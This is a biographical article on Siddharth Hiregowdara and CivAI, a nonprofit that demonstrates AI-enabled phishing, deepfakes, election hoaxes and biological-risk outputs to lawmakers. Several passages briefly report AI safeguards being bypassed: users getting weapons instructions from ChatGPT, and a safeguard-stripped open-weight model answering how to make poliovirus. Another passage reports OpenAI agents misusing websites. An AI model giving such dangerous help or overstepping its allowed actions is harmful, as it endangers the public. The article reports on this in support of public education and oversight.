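# Siddharth Hiregowdara: his career and the founding of CivAI

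## From Dartmouth and Qualia to the founding of CivAI, up to 2023

Siddharth Hiregowdara is a software engineer who co-founded CivAI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Lucas Hansen in 2023 and is now its chief executive. CivAI builds software that lets people see firsthand what AI can do, including the harm it can do, often using their own face or voice. Its audiences are mostly lawmakers, officials and civil society groups, and CivAI says it has given them more than 100 briefings. Nearly everything published about Hiregowdara concerns this work.

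Much of it deals with fraud and fakery. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In phishing, a fraudster sends a message posing as someone the victim trusts, to get money, passwords or data.

Fraudsters once had to research a victim and write a phishing message tailored to them, but software can now do both. It can also clone a colleague's voice for a phone call asking for a password. CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats*, an early page on the organization's website, cites a real case from TikTok, where scammers used a fabricated video of the YouTube star MrBeast to exploit his popularity.

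### Dartmouth and Qualia

Hiregowdara has a B.A. from Dartmouth College, where he studied computer science. Before CivAI, he worked at Qualia, a real estate software company, in what CivAI calls "various roles in product management and engineering". CivAI's two-sentence official biography of him gives no dates, job titles or named projects, so it is unclear how long he stayed at Qualia or whether he worked first in product management or engineering. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, a May 2025 article about CivAI's work with state legislators, describes both him and Hansen as software engineers but gives no more detail about his time at Qualia.

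Qualia makes software for real estate closings. In the United States, a home sale ends with a closing, when the money and the ownership change hands, and many people have to finish their work before it can happen. A title agent checks that the seller owns the property and that nobody else has a claim on it. An escrow agent holds the money until both sides have met their conditions. There is usually also a mortgage lender, and one or more real estate agents. Qualia puts all of them, along with the buyer and the seller, on one shared system, according to *Qualia*, an entry in the list of certified products from MISMO, the mortgage industry standards body. Stanford Law School, in its index of legal technology companies, describes Qualia as a cloud-based closing platform, meaning that the parties use it over the internet.

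The system's users range from title agents, who may work in it all day, to home buyers, who may see it once or twice in a lifetime and still have to understand it.

Hiregowdara met Hansen at Qualia. Hansen was one of the company's founders, which means that CivAI was at least his second venture.

### ChatGPT and the decision to start CivAI

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and Pluribus News reports that this led Hiregowdara and Hansen to launch CivAI. Hansen, using "we", said in the article that they had always thought AI would be "incredibly consequential for the world", and that ChatGPT was "a wake-up call" that the consequences would arrive within a couple of years.

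Hansen was looking back from more than two years later, and his "we" presumably includes Hiregowdara. It is unclear from the article whether Hiregowdara had the same moment of alarm or came to the idea another way. His own remark in the article is about policymakers. He hopes that whatever they decide rests on "the actual present state of the technology rather than some outdated impression of it". This differs slightly from Hansen's worry about how fast the technology is coming. Hiregowdara is concerned that officials will make rules for a version of it that no longer exists. The two worries are related, since the faster AI changes, the sooner anyone's impression of it goes out of date.

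### The organization they set up

CivAI is short for the Civic AI Security Program. The donation site Every.org lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity under the US tax code. Such a charity pays no federal income tax on its charitable work and can take tax-deductible donations, but it may not campaign for or against candidates and may lobby only within limits. This status was workable for two founders who wanted to talk to legislators about AI, as long as their main purpose was to teach.

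The source of CivAI's first-year funding is less clear. The Every.org page lists one individual donor and no foundation or company, and CivAI's description of itself on its website mentions no funder.

CivAI also received little press coverage in its founding year. The earliest item in its *Press* list, which runs to May 2024, is a January 2024 profile in GovTech, a news site for state and local government. The closest thing to a founding statement of purpose is therefore a February 2024 press release announcing that CivAI had joined a federal consortium on AI safety, in which it described itself as "dedicated to preparing state and local governments for AI security risks" (CivAI, 2024). Its present aim is broader: to educate the public about AI's capabilities and dangers. It now also hopes for a world that holds AI developers responsible for the harm they cause others, which the 2024 release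 did not mention. CivAI also looks forward to uses of AI that improve people's lives, so the founders' concern about harm does not amount to opposition to the technology.

### Software instead of research papers

CivAI's method has changed much less than its stated aim. As early as the 2024 release, CivAI said it made interactive software "instead of research papers and declarative statements", and it called the result a new kind of evidence, "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". CivAI made the same case on its early cybersecurity page, under the heading "Seeing Is Believing", arguing that people who have a practical feel for how easy AI makes crime will write better cybersecurity policy.

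This claim has some merit. A legislator who reads that software can imitate voices has to trust the writer, and may also be picturing the robotic speech of ten years ago. Hearing the software imitate their own voice avoids both problems. A demonstration that runs on current tools is also the most direct way to correct the outdated impressions that Hiregowdara worries about, because it shows what those tools can do.

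"Incontrovertible" is too strong, though, for much of what a policymaker needs to know. A demonstration can prove that an attack is possible, but it can't show how often criminals carry it out, how much money they take, or whether a proposed law would stop them. Answering those questions takes the sort of research that CivAI had chosen not to make its main product. Whoever builds a demonstration also picks which attack the audience sees. A vivid demonstration might make those questions harder to answer well if the audience judges how common a threat is by how much it startled them.

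Working software is also easier to misuse than a paper, since a convincing phishing tool can be used for real phishing. For this reason, CivAI at first kept its cybersecurity demonstrations off the public internet and showed them only to organizations it had approved. This protected against misuse but made the audience much smaller.

The founders still did some writing. Early on, CivAI published a newsletter and a toolkit for government bodies that wanted to adopt generative AI. CivAI said the toolkit offered concrete steps for following the AI risk guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that sets technical standards. The toolkit gave advice on using AI safely and was fairly conventional compared with the demonstrations.

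Still, CivAI focused mainly on software, probably in part because the two men from Qualia knew how to build it. Qualia's software also had to make a complicated process clear to people who had never encountered it and did not want to study it, and a CivAI demonstration has to do much the same for a busy official. This explanation is inferred from their careers; neither man gives it in Pluribus News. CivAI's later hiring also fits it. Its job listings call software demonstrations the core of its work, and it has advertised for technical staff to build and refine them and for a product designer to "research, design, and iterate" on them. Hiregowdara did roughly both kinds of work at Qualia.

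## CivAI's first demonstrations for governments and voters, 2023 to 2024

CivAI's first demonstrations were about cyber attacks, and the founders built them mainly for people who run state and local governments. Ian Krietzberg, then a technology reporter at the financial news site TheStreet, saw the full set in early 2024. His article, *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*, describes a phishing attack that could catch a fairly careful person, because the victim gives away a password while trying to check who sent the email. An image generator then made fake pictures of Krietzberg, which he found the most visceral part.

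Hiregowdara told him that the important parts of the attack were "the personalization and the ease", since the software only had to read a LinkedIn profile to write something compelling. He added that this was just one of many ways to use text generators for large-scale phishing. Reporters who covered CivAI in 2024 generally credited its software to the organization, so it is unclear how much of this demonstration, or any later one, Hiregowdara built himself.

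### The toolkit and the federal consortium

CivAI based its toolkit on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and it is very general because it has to suit a bank's lending model as well as a city's chatbot. City officials therefore have a lot to work out when they apply it. CivAI turned it into a series of risk analysis steps.

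NIST filled part of the same gap itself in spring 2024 with a list of 12 risks specific to generative AI. The risks include confident but false statements by models, leaks of private data, and easier hacking. Texas legislators reprinted the list that May in the House's *Interim Report* (2024) on AI. It is unclear how many governments used CivAI's version or which founder wrote it.

The toolkit was also part of what CivAI offered when it joined the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium as a founding member in February 2024. The Commerce Department had recently set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop tests and standards for AI. The consortium connected the institute with large companies, universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. CivAI said it would contribute its interactive teaching material and its experience helping those governments put AI guidelines into practice.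 Hansen spoke for CivAI in the announcement, which does not mention Hiregowdara.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security risks and work with AI companies. It is unclear what CivAI did in the consortium before then, or whether it stayed a member.

### A demonstration from start to finish

During 2024 CivAI focused increasingly on elections. It used much the same software, but now showed the risks to voters as well as to employees with passwords. In August 2024 Hansen demonstrated at the Scripps News office how little the software needed, with Liz Landers, the network's national correspondent, as his target.

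Hansen started with one photo from Landers's LinkedIn account. Within seconds he had several fake pictures of her, including one behind bars in an orange jumpsuit and another in military camouflage with a rifle. He then took 30 seconds of her speech from an online video and made a copy of her voice that could say whatever he wanted. After Landers told him that her home town was Tallahassee, Florida, he made a fake headline, in the name of a real local news outlet, about a shooter near polling places there. The headline appeared in what looked like a post from the outlet's official Twitter account, and the post told residents that voting had been moved to the following day.

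The pictures and the voice were meant to teach Landers's viewers that what they see and hear may be fake, and ideally to help them spot the signs. The polling hoax had a more specific lesson about attempts to keep people from voting, which particularly worried Hansen. These attempts can work without changing anyone's mind about a candidate, because a voter who believes the post stays home that day.

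After the election, CivAI released a public version of the demonstration, *Voter Turnout Manipulation Using AI*, in which the user picks a city and a false story and gets a matching post. CivAI says AI changes the scale at which people can produce such posts, which they could already write by hand. It estimates that writing one by hand might have taken ten minutes, while AI does it in a fraction of a second for less than a cent. At those rates, posts for 100 cities would take a person almost 17 hours and would cost less than a dollar with AI.

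That saving is real, but it covers only the writing. Somebody still has to get the post in front of voters, either by breaking into the news outlet's account or by building up a fake one that people trust. The demonstration skips this step, which may well be harder than the writing. Uses of AI to manipulate voters in 2024 included a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote. CivAI itself thinks these uses probably had little effect on the result.

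Hiregowdara is absent from the Scripps News report.

### The Texas testimony

Hansen had shown Texas legislators a similar hoax in April. Giovanni Capriglione, a Southlake Republican who chaired the state House's new select committee on AI, had asked to be the target. He described the result in WFAA's *A North Texas lawmaker says AI will impact Texas jobs*. Starting from his LinkedIn page, the software identified his county and its main newspaper, then produced an article in the paper's typeface. It also wrote a post claiming that an armed person was near voting sites in Southlake and that most polling places would close early. Hansen asked the committee to imagine that post going out in the middle of election day.

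Hansen also gave the committee an economic argument. Scammers, and foreign governments that meddle in elections, are in effect running small businesses, and AI has cut their costs. Foreign governments, for example, used to have a limited number of people who sounded fluent in English. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it, as with a watermark on AI-made images, which takes time and money to remove. This account comes from the Texas House report, whose staff used a language model to help summarize the hearing, so its paraphrases of Hansen may not be fully accurate.

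Sources disagree about which chamber heard his testimony. Pluribus News reports that it was a House select committee, while CivAI's press page lists the Texas Senate. The legislature's records support Pluribus News. Minutes from the Texas House (2024) show that the select committee met on April 29, 2024, and took invited testimony on the dangers of AI. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) for that day shows Hansen, for the Civic AI Security Program, as the only witness on this subject. The WFAA story that CivAI's press page labels "Texas Senate" is also about Capriglione's House committee.

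A Senate committee held a hearing on AI that August, but the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2024) for it includes nobody from CivAI. Hansen may have spoken to another Senate committee, but CivAI more likely mislabeled the House hearing. Hiregowdara did not testify on April 29 and appears in the House report only as Hansen's co-founder.

### The Arizona exercise

Ten days after the Texas hearing, Hiregowdara gave a live demonstration of his own in Arizona. Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, oversees Arizona's elections and was preparing for disruption by AI. According to Scripps News' *Arizona's secretary of state trains election officials on threats from AI deepfakes*, he had brought together more than 150 election workers in December 2023 for two days of tabletop exercises, in which participants respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. On May 9, 2024, Fontes ran a tabletop exercise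 for journalists, who played election officials.

Hiregowdara was one of the speakers who prepared the journalists for the role-playing exercise. MacDonald-Evoy watched him make a deepfake of Hank Stephenson, a local reporter in the room, and described it in *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (2024). Hiregowdara used a few prompts and the public information on Stephenson's LinkedIn page to create a false story about Stephenson committing fraud, with a picture of him in an orange jumpsuit that bore a New York Times watermark. Hiregowdara and another speaker, Toshi Hoo of the Institute for the Future, told the audience that the technology would only get better. They wanted the press, officials and the public to start discussing its effects right away.

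Stephenson was a shrewd choice of target because a reporter's work depends on readers believing what appears under the newspaper's name. The fake carried a famous newspaper's name and was about a colleague.

The game started before the journalists had much time to absorb any of this. Each team ran a fictional county with a budget of $30,000 for protective measures, most of which cost between $3,000 and $10,000. A day in the game passed every few seconds, and the organizers kept adding problems. One was a voicemail in the voice of an official from Fontes's office, following up on a suspicious email that had asked for a username and password. MacDonald-Evoy's team thought she sounded odd and decided to call her back. The attack resembled the one CivAI had shown Krietzberg, although it is unclear who made the voicemail.

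Noah Praetz, a former election official whose firm helped develop exercises of this kind, said in Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI* that participants usually didn't think to call back at first. Trainers had to slip in a fake message a couple of times before people began to ask whether the voice was real.

Arizona's election officials did similar exercises that May. *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024) describes one scenario, a fake headline about shootings at polling places which said that officials had moved the vote to the next day. CivAI may have supplied it, because it closely resembles the hoax that Hansen later made for Tallahassee, but Dwyer and Herndon do not identify its source. Hansen is the founder they interviewed. CivAI says that both officials and press in Arizona saw its demonstrations.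 MacDonald-Evoy's article establishes that Hiregowdara presented to the press, but it is unclear whether he also presented to the officials.

The exercise also brought him some attention outside Arizona. Five days later, Fast Company published an article about it in which, according to CivAI's summary, he discussed the need for a "societal immune response". CivAI used the same metaphor after the election, writing that society has little immunity to threats this new. On this view, a demonstration works somewhat like a vaccine, because people see the trick in a safe setting before someone uses it on them.

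### The Deepfake Sandbox

Up to this point, CivAI had shown its work mostly to small groups. On July 23, 2024, it released the Deepfake Sandbox, a free website where anyone could turn a selfie into a deepfake. CivAI (2024) said this took about five seconds. The site then showed users other recent advances, such as AI that can examine a brain scan for cancer, and a timeline of risks society might face.

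Hiregowdara spoke for this project alongside Hansen. In *CivAI’s latest program can deepfake you in under 5 seconds*, Krietzberg quoted him as saying that its purpose was to give people "a small amount of intuition" about AI and a gut feeling for how powerful it is. Hiregowdara also said that deepfakes were not new in 2024, but had become so easy to make that "the quantity has a quality all of its own". CivAI built the software behind the Sandbox entirely from models that were already available, which supports his point about how easy deepfakes are to make.

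CivAI released a public deepfake tool despite its concerns about deepfakes, but it restricted what users could ask for and strictly filtered the results. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), CivAI deleted both the selfie and the deepfake straight after processing unless the user chose to share the image. The public tool was the mildest part of CivAI's work. The demonstrations most relevant to elections, which included voice cloning and fake news stories, remained restricted, though election officials could ask to try them.

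The founders also gave the public somewhat different advice about deepfakes. In *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities* (2024), CivAI's press release for the Sandbox, Hiregowdara said that people could no longer rely on photos and video to tell what was real. In October, Hansen was still offering ways to tell. He told Dwyer and Herndon that voters should listen for small stutters in a voice and look for the wrong number of fingers in a picture, which he said would work "at least for now". For the longer term, he suggested distrusting anything that seems impossible and also makes the viewer very angry.

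Hiregowdara's view is safer to act on, because image and voice generators keep improving and visible mistakes disappear. Hansen's longer-term rule also has a weakness, since his own polling hoax would probably pass it. A report of a gunman near a polling place is frightening but doesn't seem impossible. A voter who saw one would do better to check with the county election office, as the reporters in Arizona decided to phone the official whose voice they doubted.

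## Briefing lawmakers and leading CivAI, 2025 to 2026

In mid-May 2025, CivAI briefed California legislative staffers in Sacramento. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat and tech entrepreneur on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, let CivAI copy his face and voice for the briefing. He told Pluribus News that the copies were "strikingly accurate". The staffers also saw simulated phishing emails and scandalous fake news stories. Some of this closely resembled CivAI's 2024 election work, including a false report that threats had closed polling places.

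The founders don't recommend particular laws to legislators. They said they wanted to give policymakers a "foundational education" in what AI can do, which fits Hiregowdara's hope that policy will be based on the technology as it is now. Staying out of policy probably also made it easier to get a hearing from both sides of the debate over state AI laws. The Trump administration, congressional Republicans and some governors were warning that such laws would slow innovation and help China, and the U.S. House was considering a ten-year moratorium on them.

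Two advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California, sponsored the event. The presenters didn't ask for regulation, but Lowenthal said the briefing showed that "regulation is falling far behind" the development of AI. A good copy of his voice can't show that by itself, because whether regulation is behind also depends on what the law already covers. California's governor had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI the year before.

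### Evidence that the briefings work

Lowenthal called the briefing "a wake-up call for policymakers". But he had volunteered to be copied and spoke within days of the event, so his praise shows only that the briefing impressed him. CivAI also lists a New York Times article from that week, in which a California lawmaker cited its deepfake demonstration, so at least one legislator found the demonstration useful for making a case to others.

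CivAI shared its training tool with Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, who showed it to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties and to three or four other secretary of state offices. He told Pluribus News that many more people now say they "really get it", and he thinks that seeing a deepfake of oneself "changes you". Moore's account is better evidence than Lowenthal's because he saw the reactions of many more people, and they were people who might have to deal with a real attack. But it is still an account of what people said, from someone who had chosen to use the tool.

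CivAI reports holding more than 100 briefings, but no published study appears to have measured whether they have a lasting effect. One test would be to phone election offices a few months later with a cloned voice asking for a password, then compare offices that had seen the demonstration with offices that had only read a memo. The simplest version of this test wouldn't work in Arizona, because Moore has already brought the demonstration to every county there.

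The effect on legislation would be even harder to measure. By May 2025, 25 states had passed laws on election deepfakes, and more than half of all states had passed laws on intimate ones. Many of the legislators who passed them had probably never seen a CivAI briefing. A state that passed a deepfake law after a briefing might well have passed it anyway.

Another objection is that a demonstration can't show how common an attack is. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an AI Frontiers essay against restricting open AI models, says that risk depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those two estimates. The essay doesn't discuss CivAI, but by its standard, a demonstration mainly helps an official judge how bad a harm would be.

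CivAI's case for first-hand experience addresses a different problem: people underestimate AI or take little interest in it. An official who believes software can't convincingly imitate a colleague will probably pay little attention to estimates of how often it happens. Figures on real attacks also become available only after people have been attacked. The two positions are compatible, since an official can watch a demonstration and then ask for the figures.

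### Biological risk in Washington

By the time they presented in Sacramento, the founders had also presented to staff at NIST, a multistate group of legislators studying AI regulation, law enforcement officials around Washington, and AARP, the membership organization for older Americans. The Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris had featured their demonstration in February 2025. They had also begun to show how AI could increase the threat of biological attacks.

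By early January 2026, CivAI had taken an app on this subject to Washington, where it gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, according to the TIME newsletter *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Hiregowdara described one meeting with senior staff at a congressional office that works on national security and intelligence. Lobbyists from a major AI company had visited them two weeks earlier. CivAI showed the staff an AI producing what he called "really detailed instructions" for making a biological threat. He said they were shocked and brought up what the lobbyists had told them.

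This meeting shows that demonstrations can also test companies' claims, a use to which the objection about frequency doesn't apply. If a company tells Congress that its safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help, one counterexample from that model proves the company wrong, no matter how often criminals ask for such help. Staff who hear regularly from well-funded companies may have few other ways to check what they are told.

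The biological demonstration is harder for its audience to judge than the earlier ones. Lowenthal could tell how good the copy of his voice was because he knows his own voice, but few congressional staff could tell whether laboratory instructions would work. Detailed instructions can still contain a mistake that ruins them, and following them takes equipment and practical skill. The staff therefore had to trust CivAI about how dangerous the output was, much as they would have to trust a research paper.

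CivAI has good reason to keep this app private, but this means most outside biologists cannot check it. Independent specialists could examine the output and tell officials how much it would help an attacker. It is unclear whether CivAI has arranged such a review.

CivAI says in its job board entry that it makes private demonstrations for policymakers on bioweapons and mass surveillance. Its public demonstrations cover subjects such as deepfakes, election interference and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

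In September 2026, Politico published an article about CivAI's efforts to make lawmakers aware of AI surveillance. According to the headline, AI can find out in seconds whether someone owns a gun, goes to church or does yoga. CivAI's first phishing demonstration also used personal information, taken from the target's LinkedIn profile. If a surveillance demonstration used legislators' own data, they could check its accuracy themselves.

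### The voice game

In August 2025, CivAI released *We Need to Talk*, a game for the public that it had spent six months developing. The player talks aloud with AI characters and tries to persuade them. The characters laugh, cry and yell convincingly enough that the game opens with a warning that their distress can be unsettling. Its 16 episodes are divided into three storylines. One deals with emotional and ethical situations, another with strange encounters that CivAI thinks are not far off, and the third, "The Orion Project", with a fictional company on the verge of creating superhuman AI.

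Hansen said in Speech Technology's *CivAI Launches AI Voice Game to Demonstrate the Future of AI* that CivAI wanted the game to "overcome the indifference many people have around AI". In his view, ChatGPT can be so stupid that people notice its mistakes and miss the larger change. CivAI similarly says in its article about the game that it wants players to feel the present state of AI "at a gut level" and learn that AI is "already freakishly advanced".

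The game also departs somewhat from the founders' earlier method of showing what software can do today, such as copying a legislator's voice. "The Orion Project" combines a real capability, the voice, with an invented story about what AI companies may face in the future. A convincing voice doesn't make the story more likely. CivAI openly says that the game highlights difficult decisions it expects as AI becomes more powerful, but a player might still leave with more confidence in the forecast than the software justifies. The voice serves Hiregowdara's aim of showing people the current state of the technology much better than the plot does.

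In September 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on the risks of AI, showed the game at a summit at the Vatican.

CivAI's later public work has dealt more with how AI models themselves behave. In January 2026, The Decoder covered a demonstration of models' opinions in which the Grok models from Elon Musk's company consistently preferred Musk to Mahatma Gandhi. Establishing a consistent preference takes repeated questions, so the demonstration is closer to research than a single deepfake is. By June 2026, the latest item on CivAI's home page was an article called "How to turn your AI evil".

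### Op-eds and policy proposals

CivAI began arguing for particular policies soon after the Sacramento briefing. In July 2025, it called in The Hill for stronger safeguards and oversight after controversies over Grok. That October, NBC News reported that users could bypass ChatGPT's safety systems to get instructions for weapons. CivAI said the United States needed an independent regulator to make sure AI companies prevent catastrophic misuse. It is unclear which staff member said this.

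The same month, The Wall Street Journal published a CivAI op-ed by Hansen on AI psychosis, an informal name for the delusions that some people develop or deepen while talking to chatbots. Hansen called the problem a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes companies to lower their standards. If that is right, a single company has little reason to act alone, because customers can move to a less careful rival. This is a common argument for rules that bind every company.

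The Journal published a second op-ed, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster", on August 11, 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. CivAI argued for policies to reduce the risks from powerful open-weight models.

Andrew Yoon, CivAI's head of research, probably wrote this op-ed, although its authorship is unconfirmed. Two days later, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) described a test Yoon had run on the same subject. He asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

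The test illustrates a common argument that safety controls on open-weight models are pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, rejects this argument. He points out that people can defeat the safeguards on closed models too, and thinks the government should test both kinds. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but would ban those that fail the government's tests. He argues that a ban could partly work because most people get these models from websites and cloud companies within reach of US law.

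Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), published the day before the op-ed, is more favorable to open-weight models. It argues that they are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalizing them would give other countries the lead in open models. Yoon's test shows that one altered model would answer a terrible question, but it doesn't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show whether the answer was correct or how much harder it would have been to get the same answer from a closed model.

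In October 2026, CivAI was advertising for two full-time policy staff, a director and an analyst, to research policies on the risks of advanced AI and help communicate the results. Both jobs could be based in Berkeley or Washington, while its technical, design and program management jobs were in Berkeley only.

CivAI's call for an independent regulator is a clear departure from the restraint its founders described in May 2025, because it recommends a specific policy, even if it does so in a newspaper. Its briefings may still be neutral, since nothing in the op-eds or job listings shows that CivAI has started asking lawmakers to support particular bills during demonstrations. As chief executive, Hiregowdara presumably approves of these proposals, but he hasn't put his name to any of them, so it is unclear how far his own position has changed.

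The change has some merit, because officials frightened by a demonstration are likely to ask what they should do about it. It also gives CivAI a reason to be more careful with its demonstrations, since it chooses which dangers to show and now has public positions that some of those dangers support. A legislator watching a demonstration about an open-weight model should know that CivAI wants new policies on such models.

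### Hiregowdara's present role

In early December 2026, CivAI listed Hiregowdara as chief executive and co-founder in a leadership team of three. Elliot Lewis, the chief of staff, previously worked in venture capital and journalism. Yoon was an early engineer at the financial technology company Highbeam and at Toast, and has worked on machine learning and AI products. CivAI has at most ten employees, according to its job board entry, so Hiregowdara probably does much more of the daily work than the head of a large nonprofit would. His account of the congressional meeting suggests that he still gives briefings.

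It is unclear when he became chief executive. Pluribus News called both men founders in May 2025 without giving either a more senior title.

Hansen's present role is also unclear. He isn't on the leadership list, but he could still be on the board or work for CivAI in some other way. He was still speaking for CivAI as its co-founder when the voice game came out in August 2025, and he wrote the op-ed that October.

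Hiregowdara's only confirmed broadcast interview of 2026 was on the AARP California podcast, where he discussed the latest trends in AI. CivAI dates the interview to July 9. AARP was a natural host because it had already received a CivAI presentation, and elder fraud is one of the main subjects of CivAI's briefings for civil society groups. His only other known press appearance from around this time is in the TIME newsletter about the Washington demonstrations.

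CivAI's press coverage grew quickly, so he may have given more interviews. CivAI lists two items for September 2025 and 15 for September 2026. Many of the 2026 items are comments on security incidents involving AI agents. In one case, CivAI found several more websites that OpenAI's agents had misused. CivAI usually credits these comments to the organization, and the podcast is the only entry that names a staff member.

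Hiregowdara may have spoken for CivAI in three media appearances that September, but the speaker is unconfirmed in each case. The first was in Politico's article on surveillance, published on September 1. On September 14, someone from CivAI explained on NBC's Meet the Press Now why regulation was urgent. Two days later, CivAI was on CBC Radio in Canada to discuss Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the risk that AI systems will start to improve themselves. NBC's headline called its guest an "AI researcher", which fits Yoon's job slightly better than Hiregowdara's, but news programs use the term loosely.
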